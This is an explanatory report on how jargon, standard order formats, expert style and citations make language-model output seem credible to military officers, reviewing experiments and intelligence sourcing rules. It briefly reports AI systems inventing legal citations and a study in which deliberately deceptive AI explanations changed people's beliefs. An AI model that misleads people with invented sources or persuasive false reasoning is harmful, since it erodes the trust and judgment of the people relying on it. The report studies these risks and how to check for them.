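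On 18 July 2025, researchers at the college watched a team in a Pacific war game use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the players realized this only half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their war-game evidence anecdotal, and one remark shows little about officers in general. But a list comparing the resources the plan required with those the force had would have let the team check it in a few minutes.

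Models have become much better at calculation since then, so simple arithmetic errors should be rarer. But a model can still do every sum correctly and leave out the length of the column, or plan with trucks that the brigade does not have. Telling the model which reference data to use can make such work easier to check. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a military exercise in which students had two hours of training on writing prompts and on when to override the model. They learned, for example, to name the tables it should use to calculate the chance that a missile destroys its target. Another officer can then look up the number in the same table.

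## Doctrinal vocabulary and order formats

Army officers write in standard terms and formats, and a language model can reproduce both. An officer who takes correct terms and a full set of headings as evidence of a sound plan is relying on a credibility cue, a feature of a text that readers treat as a sign that it is correct.

### The five-paragraph order

An operation order has five paragraphs, always in the same sequence:

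1. Situation: the enemy, friendly forces and the terrain.
2. Mission: who will do what, when, where and why, usually in one sentence.
3. Execution: how the units will do it.
4. Sustainment: fuel, ammunition, food, repairs and medical care.
5. Command and signal: who is in charge, where they will be and how they will communicate.

The contents list of *ATTP 5-0.1*, an older Army guide for staffs, shows that the annexes have set formats too. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) advises an officer facing a blank running estimate to start with forces available, their status, tasks and facts. Much of this information comes from the higher headquarters' order and the shared picture of where units are, so the first stage of an estimate largely involves copying it carefully.

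A format gives every topic a place, so somebody will probably notice if the sustainment paragraph leaves out fuel. But a format does not make the entries true or consistent with each other, and a completed one may still be of little use. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the running estimates on display in an operations cell did not give the commander enough information to make decisions.

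Here is a short invented order:

> 1. SITUATION. One enemy company defends Objective IRON, north of the River LENN. The river is unfordable. The bridge on Route GOLD is intact and rated Class 50.
>
> 2. MISSION. 1st Brigade attacks at 0500 on 14 May to seize Objective IRON in order to protect the division's northern flank.
>
> 3. EXECUTION. 2nd Battalion fixes the enemy by fire from the south bank. 1st Battalion (tanks), the main effort, crosses on Route GOLD, masses combat power at the decisive point and seizes Objective IRON.
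>
> 4. SUSTAINMENT. 1st Battalion has priority for fuel and ammunition.
>
> 5. COMMAND AND SIGNAL. The brigade commander moves with 1st Battalion.

The plan correctly uses "seize" to mean taking a place by force and "fix" to mean stopping an enemy from moving away. But it fails because it sends the brigade's Class 70 tanks over a bridge that carries vehicles only up to Class 50.

If an order sends tanks over a bridge that cannot carry them, the standard format can leave the mistake hard to see. The bridge's rating is in paragraph 1, the crossing is in paragraph 3, and the tanks' rating is not in the order. The format has no heading for comparing the two ratings, so a reader who checks the order against the template will find all five paragraphs in place. An engineer would probably catch the mistake. The format would help, because engineers know where to look for the bridge's rating, but they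 would still have to know what the tanks weigh.

The phrase "masses combat power at the decisive point" has a different problem, which is that it sounds like a method but doesn't explain how the tanks will take the objective. In American doctrine, a decisive point is roughly something a commander can act on to gain a marked advantage. The phrase therefore means only that the battalion will gain an advantage by concentrating its strength where doing so brings one.

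### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Psychologists have tested whether technical terms make that kind of empty explanation more convincing. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine online experiments with 6,698 people. In the first, 737 people read circular explanations, which restate what they are supposed to explain. One said that scented candles cause bladder cancer because burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer.

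Each explanation had three versions. One was plain, one added a technical term ("base excision repair", a way that cells mend their DNA), and one replaced some of the plain words with the term to keep the length about the same. Two more experiments did this with minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones, which gave the main steps from cause to effect. People rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

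| | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How satisfying: circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| How satisfying: minimal | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| How satisfying: complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| How comprehensible: circular | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.77 |
| How comprehensible: minimal | 4.82 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| How comprehensible: complete | 5.23 | 4.68 | 4.40 |

(The jargon columns come from adding the estimated effects to the plain ratings.)

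Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. When it replaced plain words, people found those explanations both harder to understand and more satisfying. When it was added to the plain words, the small drop in comprehensibility could be due to chance.

Added jargon also removed about half of the gap in satisfaction ratings between complete and circular explanations. Complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher than circular ones without jargon and 0.83 points higher with it. This comparison is between separate groups of people, but a later experiment with both kinds of explanation had a similar result. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with complete ones about the same. Even so, people rated complete explanations without jargon well above circular ones with it.

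Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers assume the jargon fills a gap in the explanation. When they asked people how many gaps each explanation had, people saw fewer in a circular explanation if it contained jargon. The effect held even when the terms were nonsense, such as "dryholysis and egenacidosis" in an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases. These are scrambled versions of real terms, so readers could not have learned anything from them. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, so perceived expertise doesn't explain why only circular ones became more satisfying.

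Two remedies reduced jargon's advantage but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, people had to answer a follow-up question that the circular explanation gave them no way to answer, and the advantage fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another, they had to write their own explanation, and it fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. These figures are calculated from the published estimates.

In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, asking ChatGPT follow-up questions rarely changed people's answers, whereas here the readers had to answer the questions themselves. A commander could likewise ask a staff officer to explain, without using the order's phrases, how the tanks will cross the river. The officer would then have to think about the bridge, though nobody has tested this method on officers.

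People who read jargon also pass some of it on. Of the usable explanations written by people who had read one with jargon, 22.3% kept some of it. New readers rated those 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain text, but explanations that dropped the jargon did not score significantly higher. An empty phrase carried over from a model's draft could therefore lead a colonel to rate a captain's estimate more highly.

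The experiments tested laypeople and measured their satisfaction, not whether they accepted an answer. The habit is also sometimes reasonable, because, as Cruz and Lombrozo point out, an unfamiliar term can stand for knowledge that somebody else has. In several of their experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert, which is a good response in a headquarters where an engineer is available.

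### Jargon that puts readers off

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), 650 Americans read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Those who read versions with jargon rated the text 4.57 out of 7 for ease of processing, compared with 5.27 among those who read versions without it. Definitions that appeared when readers moved the mouse over a term made no significant difference. People who found the text harder to process were more inclined to resist its message.

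The two results fit together fairly well. Jargon seems to make bad explanations more appealing but good ones less so. Bullock and colleagues replaced plain words with jargon in ordinary descriptions, which had no obvious gap for it to fill. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon used this way in a complete explanation made it less satisfying and harder to understand.

Hillary Shulman, who worked on the 2019 experiment, found signs of both effects in a later one. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, gave 393 people a message about emergency policy, flood risk or COVID-19 during the first weeks of the American lockdowns. Jargon made the policy and flood messages harder to read but had no significant effect on the COVID-19 message. Their explanation is that people put up with difficult wording when the subject is urgent, which would often apply to a staff at war.

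The paper stresses that jargon made the less urgent messages less persuasive, but this finding covers only the effect jargon had by making them harder to read. Among people who found a message equally easy to read, those who read the version with jargon rated it 0.35 points more credible. Adding the two effects gives a small net gain in credibility for all three subjects, from about 0.1 points for policy to 0.4 for COVID-19. The sum is rough because the researchers could not randomly assign how easy people found the text.

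Doctrinal terms should be easy for most officers to read. Shulman told Ohio State News that jargon is appropriate for scientific audiences, and the same presumably applies to military ones. Doctrinal terms may therefore make advice more credible to officers without annoying them, but officers also know the terms well enough to notice when they are used without meaning. Someone from another service or an allied army may not know them that well, and may not ask what they mean. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) found in an experiment that jargon made employees less inclined to seek or share information.

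### Explanations in an expert's style

Vocabulary is only part of what makes a text sound expert. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

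Average trust was 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones. When people said they had relied on the explanation, as they did in about 65% of cases, the averages were almost equal, at 4.59 and 4.53. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations retained the most trust when they had a neutral tone, authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics, and reasoning typical of the subject. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. The most trusted style is close to that of a staff estimate, which contains no flattery that a suspicious reader might notice.

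The evidence for citations is stronger than the evidence for tone. Of the ten combinations that gained the most trust, six had a neutral tone, but so did six of the ten that lost the most. Citations or statistics appeared in four of the top ten and none of the bottom ten. With 126 possible combinations, each one's score is probably based on few ratings.

Trust also varied by subject. People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in politics and history (3.82 against 4.92). An estimate of what an enemy government will do seems closer to politics and history, so readers might be more critical of it than the overall averages suggest. People were good at distrusting wrong answers to easy questions, but they trusted wrong answers to hard questions slightly more than right ones.

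The experiment has two limitations. The researchers discarded the explanations that a language model judged least trustworthy, so the remaining wrong ones were probably more convincing than ordinary mistakes. They also measured stated trust, so the results do not give the two acceptance rates.

### How much good form is worth

Before language models, a well-formed estimate was some evidence that the staff had done the work. Suppose a headquarters received 200 estimates, half of them sound, and that 90 of the sound ones and 40 of the unsound ones were well formed. A well-formed estimate would then have a 69% chance of being sound (90 of 130), compared with 50% for all estimates.

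Suppose a model writes 200 estimates, of which 100 are sound and 100 are unsound, and 99% of each kind are well formed. Of the 198 well-formed estimates, 99 are sound, so a well-formed estimate still has a 50% chance of being sound.

| Who wrote the estimates | Chance that a well-formed one is sound | Chance that a badly formed one is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 69% | 14% |
| Officers half, a model half | 58% | 15% |
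| A model | 50% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows that readers of the model's estimates lose nearly all of the warnings that bad form gives, a loss that is easier to overlook. A badly formed estimate from an officer has only a 14% chance of being sound, so bad form is a stronger signal than good form. In this example, officers produce 70 badly formed estimates and the model produces two.

The middle row may be the most realistic for now. If readers cannot tell which estimates a model wrote, and still trust good form as much as they always have, they will believe a well-formed estimate has a 69% chance of being sound when the true figure is 58%.

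These figures are invented, and a good model might produce sound estimates far more than half the time. But the format would still not help a reader find the unsound ones.

Good form is also relatively easy to automate. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes a system of language models that writes the movement and maneuver part of an order. The paper classes this task as "Green", its category for work that mostly rephrases existing information and involves little ambiguity or deep reasoning.

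Substance is harder to get right than vocabulary and format. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before it considers solutions. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. Experts had listed 1,257 requirements across ten such crises, and a separate model marked the briefs against these requirements, giving no credit for style or formatting.

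The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, but only 33% when the model had to infer it. About 60% of the failures were omissions. For example, one set of documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 referred only to "willing regional partners". The phrase is good staff language, and a reader who hasn't seen the documents would have no reason to object to it.

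Headings can also mislead, because a commander who sees a statement under "Facts" will assume somebody has confirmed it. The experts had also listed specific mistakes to watch for, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. In the part of the brief on known facts, models made the listed mistake 44% of the time.

The test had no briefs by human staffs, so it can't show whether officers would have done better. They leave things out too.

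### Four models at the Army War College

Models have more than the doctrinal vocabulary. The U.S. Army War College gives senior officers an oral examination after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that eight faculty members gave this examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. All four passed, with Claude averaging an A and the others a B+.

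That took real competence, because the models had no course materials and the examiners made up follow-up questions on the spot, which would be hard to answer with buzzwords alone. Communication was only a third of the grade, and Claude scored just as highly for strategic thinking and for combining ideas from different courses. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better than average for graduating students, and one called Claude "definitely better than most students".

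Style could still have raised the grades. The top communication grade calls for speaking "confidently", with few or no stumbles. One examiner found ChatGPT's answers "buzzwordy", meaning correct but without much substance, yet ChatGPT still averaged a B+. ChatGPT also described an outdated system for setting equipment requirements as current, and Gemini gave the wrong name for the joint forces' main warfighting concept. The examiners caught these errors because they knew the subject.

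All the examiners knew they were grading AI, which could have made them harsher or more generous. Boyce and colleagues suggest having examiners grade anonymous transcripts in future. The examination also tests whether someone can discuss strategy, so a pass is little evidence that a model would notice that a bridge is too weak for a brigade's tanks. All four companies have since released newer models, which may do better at both tasks.

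Most of the models' weaknesses appeared in their answers to follow-up questions. One examiner would have given Gemini high grades on its first answer alone but lowered them after hearing all three. Its voice also became garbled as the session went on, which probably counted against it. A written estimate is more like the first answer, because no one has questioned it yet. To test it further, a commander has to ask follow-up questions and needs someone in the room who can tell whether the replies are right.

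## Citations and source links

A citation makes an answer easier to check, since an officer with no expert to ask can still look up the source. It also makes the answer seem more credible, because an answer with a link looks researched even if nobody opens the link. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of eight AI users interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers in the 308-person trivia experiment, but those sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

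### Good and bad links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of making some links bad. In March and April 2024 they recruited 4,927 Americans who roughly matched the adult population, though with too few people over 65. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

Each participant read answers to nine search queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Everyone read the same wording, and the researchers changed only what came with it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure trust. Participants also rated how willing they were to share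 the answer with a friend.

| Compared with a plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With source links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With a score for how many users found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Labelled as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The effect of links on trust is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation by a rough calculation. It is also less certain than it looks, because the main analysis treats one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, and about 3% of the reshuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. That is still reasonable evidence that links raise trust.

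For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and irrelevant in two. Each person in the links group saw three of these versions. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. The true drop could plausibly be as large as 0.05, or about half of what links had added. The other links in each answer were unchanged, so the experiment cannot show how people would react if every source were invented.

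The experiment also does not show that bad links made people believe false answers, because replacing a link did not change the answer, and an answer with a broken link can still be true. The experiment measured trust, so it does not give the two acceptance rates.

Google's answer on how governments fight inflation wrongly included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", a title that was enough to reveal the mistake. Links still significantly raised trust in this answer, although they had no significant effect on trust in six of the other eight.

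The highlighting marked statements in green where Google had found similar content and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but people saw either orange alone or both colours, never green alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If the two versions were about equally common, orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points and both colours hardly changed it. The researchers had put orange on claims that conflicted with evidence online, so readers were probably right to trust those answers less.

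### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached sources unrelated to the question to some of ChatGPT's answers. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some one and some five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it.

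For one group, the addresses came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer ChatGPT had already written, so even these "valid" citations were not its sources. For another group, the addresses came from other people's questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random citations raised it by 0.13.

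The paper's abstract states that citations significantly raised trust even when they were random, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. The 0.13-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, by a rough calculation, and the margin is wider if one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Random citations may have raised trust a little or not at all.

People looked at a web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Those who looked trusted the answer less, but the experiment cannot show why. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or begun to doubt it after finding an irrelevant address. Finding a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in the answers that followed.

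### Search results beside the answer

Readers seem to judge answers better when they can see the evidence without clicking. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each judged nine answers written by language models. Three were true, three contained a small falsehood and three a large one. For example, the true answer to a question about what happens if you swallow gum said that it passes through the body. The slightly wrong answer added that gum can often block the intestines, and the badly wrong one said that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

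One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results, presented as if the model had supplied them. A third had to run a Google search and upload a screenshot of the results. People rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| | True | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong | True minus slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
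| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Supplied search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers about as much as their own searches did, but only their own searches raised ratings of true answers. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people are wary of an AI system that offers evidence for its own answer. They suggest that fields such as defence might require users to search for themselves, though supplied results helped people catch errors about as well with less effort.

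Both kinds of search helped people tell true answers from slightly wrong ones, roughly doubling the gap between the two. But the questions were easy to settle online, unlike questions about an enemy's plans, and about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. People also rated the model lower when they had search results (about 3.3 out of 5, against 3.55 without), which gives developers some reason to leave them out.

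Two newer studies also put the evidence close to the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window showing the analysis behind a statement about data. People tended to rate correct statements as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect ones as less accurate. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matched a model's claims to evidence in research papers. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

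### Checking outside the laboratory

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study that recorded behaviour, in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. If officers opened the source for 12% of a model's answers, chosen without regard to which were wrong, they would miss about 88 of every 100 bad citations.

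Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real conversations on a much larger scale. They collected 489,283 pairs of a model's answer and the user's next message, from people who had shared their chats publicly or agreed to their collection. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those answers, 31.9% invoked some authority, such as "research" or "experts", and 1.33% gave a web address.

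Both figures need correcting. A program found the appeals to authority by matching word patterns, and a human reviewer agreed with only 67% of a small sample of its matches. Applying that rate reduces the 31.9% to about 21%, before counting any appeals the program missed. The 1.33% probably understates what users saw, because the saved records had lost some links. Perplexity normally shows its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contained a web address. The true gap is therefore likely to be smaller than reported, though an officer who copies an answer into a document can also lose its links.

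Users visibly questioned 28.7% of the answers, either by asking for support or by disputing them. They may have checked some of the other 71.3% too, since the records include neither clicks nor visits to other sites. If an officer checked an answer about a field manual against the manual, found it was right and typed "now draft the order", Biswas and Lin's method would count that as accepting without a visible check. Someone who found an error and left the conversation for good would not appear in the figures, because there would be no next message.

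Users were more likely to question an answer that contained a web address than one that didn't. This seems to be evidence against the idea that links reassure people, but people who are already sceptical may be the ones who ask for links.

### How retrieval from a library works

A model that answers from memory can produce a reference in the same way as it produces any other text, without looking anything up. Many tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages in a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from them. The collection might be the web or a library of Army manuals. A typical system has four steps:

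1. A program cuts each document into short passages and labels them with the title and page.
2. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. When an officer asks a question, the program turns the question into a list as well and picks the passages whose lists are most like it.
4. The language model receives the question and those passages, writes an answer and cites the labels.

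A common measure of likeness between a question q and a passage p is

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

where q · p means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. The highest possible score is 1.

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show a problem. Suppose the question becomes (3, 4), a paragraph in the current manual becomes (4, 3) and the matching paragraph in an old edition becomes (5, 12). The current paragraph scores 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the old one scores 63 ÷ 65 = 0.97, so the program ranks the old one first. The score depends on subject matter and wording, not on which edition is in force, so someone has to remove old editions from the library or tell the program to skip them.

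### Four ways a citation can fail

Retrieval tends to make answers more accurate, as Ding and colleagues note, but a citation can still go wrong in several ways. The examples below are invented and use the Army's staff manual, FM 6-0.

| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage does not exist | The model cites a paragraph that lets tanks cross a bridge too weak for them, but the manual has no such paragraph | Look for the paragraph |
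| It does not support the claim | The model writes that staffs must update running estimates every six hours, but the paragraph it cites calls for continuous updates | Read the paragraph |
| It is out of date | The model correctly quotes the 2014 edition on how to deliver a briefing, but the Army has since issued a new edition | Find the current edition and compare |
| It is true but does not settle the question | An officer asks whether the attack on Objective IRON will work, and the model cites the format for orders and confirms that all five paragraphs are there | Work out what else the answer depends on |

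The best-known case of invented sources is the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. As Biswas and Lin recount, a federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted court decisions made up by an AI system. Invented sources are more likely to be caught in a lawsuit than in a staff estimate, because a lawsuit has opposing lawyers with every reason to look them up.

Readers who are supposed to check references often don't. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 peer reviewers of research papers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Yet 31 of 75 researchers who used AI said they saw invented references often or very often. Retrieval should make invented references rare, since a program can reject any citation that doesn't match a passage in the library.

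The same program would accept a real passage that does not support the claim. Li and Aral found an example among the Google answers they collected. An answer on vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended it for a much wider age range. A reader could have seen the difference by opening the article and comparing the ages.

An out-of-date passage is harder to catch, because the link opens a real manual that contains the words the model quoted. The officer has to know, or think to ask, whether there is a newer edition. A tool can help by printing the date and status of each publication beside the citation.

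If a cited passage does not exist, opening the link will nearly always show this. But it will almost never show that a true passage does not settle the question, even when the link leads to the current edition. The order for Objective IRON, for example, has all five paragraphs and still fails at the bridge. Extra citations could make this problem worse, because an officer may spend the available time confirming them.

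A single figure for a tool's "citation accuracy" would hide these differences. A headquarters could instead take 200 cited claims from its own work, have officers check each one and count the four failures separately. The sample has to be fairly large because even if officers found no invented citations among the 200, the true rate of invented citations could plausibly be as high as 1.5% (about 3 ÷ 200).

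### What US intelligence rules require

American intelligence agencies already have rules that address much of this. Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out how analysts must cite their sources. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, and the Federation of American Scientists dates it to January 2015.

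Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or base a specific judgment on one. The note must include the source's producer, its date, a page number if there is one, and enough detail for a reader to find it. Analysts should cite the most original source available. If a reader who opened the source would not see why it matters, the analyst must explain this in the text.

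Analysts must also describe anything that affects how far to believe a source, such as its age, possible bias or the chance that an enemy planted it. For the product as a whole, the directive strongly encourages a statement of how good the sources are, which ones matter most and where they conflict. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much research they did. A model's answer with ten loosely related links added would break that rule.

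These requirements match the four failures fairly well. A precise identifier exposes an invented source, and an explanation of relevance makes it harder to cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. Dates help identify old editions. The summary statement comes closest to addressing true but inconclusive evidence, since it prompts the analyst to judge whether the sources together are strong enough. A model can write all of this too, and its description of a source may be as unreliable as its answer, so the rules work best when the analyst has read the source.

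A December 2024 supplement to ICD 206 tells intelligence officers how to cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including generative systems, according to Federal News Network. ICD 206 itself requires agencies to keep a record of sources that might disappear, such as a chat session transcript, for at least a year. In 2015 a chat session presumably meant a chat between people, but a conversation with a language model disappears just as easily.

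Most staff products fall outside the directive, which covers only the types of analysis that intelligence agencies have designated. These would not normally include a logistics estimate or an operation order. Even in covered products, agencies may leave out source notes when an urgent requirement makes them impractical, and the directive lists unit-level military operations as an example. The agency must then reissue the product with full sourcing within 30 days, but by then the commander will usually have acted on it.

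## Whether professional expertise protects officers

An officer with no time to open a model's sources has to rely on what they already know. They may know the subject, such as how much weight a military bridge can carry, how AI systems tend to go wrong, or the particular situation, such as that last night's flood damaged the bridge. Most participants in the experiments so far had little such knowledge, so officers could plausibly do better.

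### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then saw a one-line recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Their main analysis covers AI advice on the easier aircraft, which participants could identify by looking carefully.

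| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the advisor was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the advisor was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |

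(The third and fourth rows combine AI and human advisors.)

The second row is the fairer comparison because it covers only the trials where the advice was wrong. It also allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are about 4 points either way for the cadets and 3 for the public, so the difference is probably real.

Kahn and colleagues call the cadets "better calibrated", partly because they changed their answers nearly twice as often for an advisor described as well tested as for the other advisor, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Giving more weight to a tested system makes sense outside the laboratory, but in this experiment the tested advisor was no more likely to be right. The cadets therefore responded more than the public did to a credibility cue that was unrelated to accuracy.

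The cadets also changed their answers less often, regardless of who gave the advice. Someone who ignored all advice would never follow a wrong recommendation, so the test is whether the cadets also accepted correct advice. The paper's figures don't show whether they did. It reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of all trials and the public in 45.1%, and calls this algorithm aversion. But only about half the trials had correct advice, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and had nothing to change.

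The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjusted comparison controls for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

The task was very different from work in a headquarters. The cadets were about 23 on average and had never served as staff officers. Years of service might make an officer better at spotting bad advice, or just more confident. The advice was also a single line, with no polish, jargon or argument. The experiment therefore tested whether cadets defer to a machine, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would resist a persuasive paragraph from one.

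### Knowing the subject

The clearest evidence on experience comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

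| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Great experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Moderate experience hardly helped. The suggestions came with no prose to make them more convincing.

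*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how the form of an explanation affects professionals. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from OpenAI's GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

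| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |

(For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top. The ranges run between cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it was not.)

Step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, whereas explanations seemed to make people more likely to accept wrong answers in the trivia experiment with 308 participants. The radiologists could compare each step with the scan in front of them. With step-by-step reasoning, their overall accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format,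 so some of the differences in the table may come from the cases.

The list did worst, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest this is because a list of named options makes people less likely to think of one that isn't on it. Military staffs also compare lists of options. If a model proposes five courses of action that all use a damaged bridge, an officer may choose between them without thinking of one that avoids the bridge.

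People can feel knowledgeable without being experts. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to each rate how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements seemed. After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some participants also saw an explanation for the verdict. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with explanations.

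Participants in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) rated their own knowledge of each topic. Higher self-rated knowledge did not fully protect them from deceptive explanations, and some people who were confident in their knowledge were swayed more. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, so the result doesn't show that real experts are just as vulnerable. But a headquarters is likely to have some officers who overrate their expertise, and the result may apply to them.

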